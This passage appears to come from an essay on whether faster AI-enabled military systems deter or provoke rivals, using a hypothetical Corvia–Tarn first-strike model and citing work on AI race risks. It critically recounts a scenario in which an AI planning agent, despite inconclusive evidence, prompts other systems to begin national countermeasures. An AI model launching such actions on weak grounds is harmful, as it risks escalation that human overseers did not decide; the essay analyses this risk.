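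They mostly use "first mover" to mean the first country to adopt the technology, though disrupting an enemy before it acts comes close to striking first. They offer no trials or wars as evidence. Their opening story is also less reassuring than they seem to intend. In it, an AI agent notices that commodity prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but the planning agent still alerts human planners and prompts other systems to begin national countermeasures. A rival that detected those countermeasures would have to guess their purpose.

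Still, one good argument for speed is that an aggressor hoping to seize an island before anyone can react will reconsider if its target can react in minutes. The effect on a frightened rival depends on what the speed is used for. If Corvia gets faster at detecting attacks and protecting its forces, the effect is the same as making its network resilient, and the thresholds rise to 0.83 for Corvia and 0.70 for Tarn. If Corvia gets faster only at finding and destroying Tarn's launchers, its score for striking first might rise from 60 to 70, and Tarn's score for being struck first might fall from 30 to 20. Both thresholds would then drop from 0.625 to 0.5.

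The same software often does both jobs, and Tarn cannot tell from outside how Corvia will use it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Deterrence by speed works only if the slower side knows it is slower. Rendall and colleagues also warn that racing leaves less time to make decisions in a crisis.

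Speed should deter a rival that is considering a deliberate attack, knows it would be caught, and cannot disable the fast system with its first strike. The software must also be accurate enough that its owner does not act on false alarms. If the rival mainly fears being attacked, the same speed gives it a reason to strike first.

Hotlines, promises and delays work best between two governments that would both rather avoid a war but might start one by mistake. Against a government that has already decided to attack, as Washington had in February 2026, they mostly give the attacker more time to prepare. Resilience is useful in either case, because an aggressor or a frightened neighbour gains less by striking first if the other side's network can survive the first night.

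Corvia could combine the two policies by buying software that detects an attack within minutes while keeping its missiles in the depot. It could not act on the warning at once, so it would also need launchers and links that could survive until the missiles arrived.
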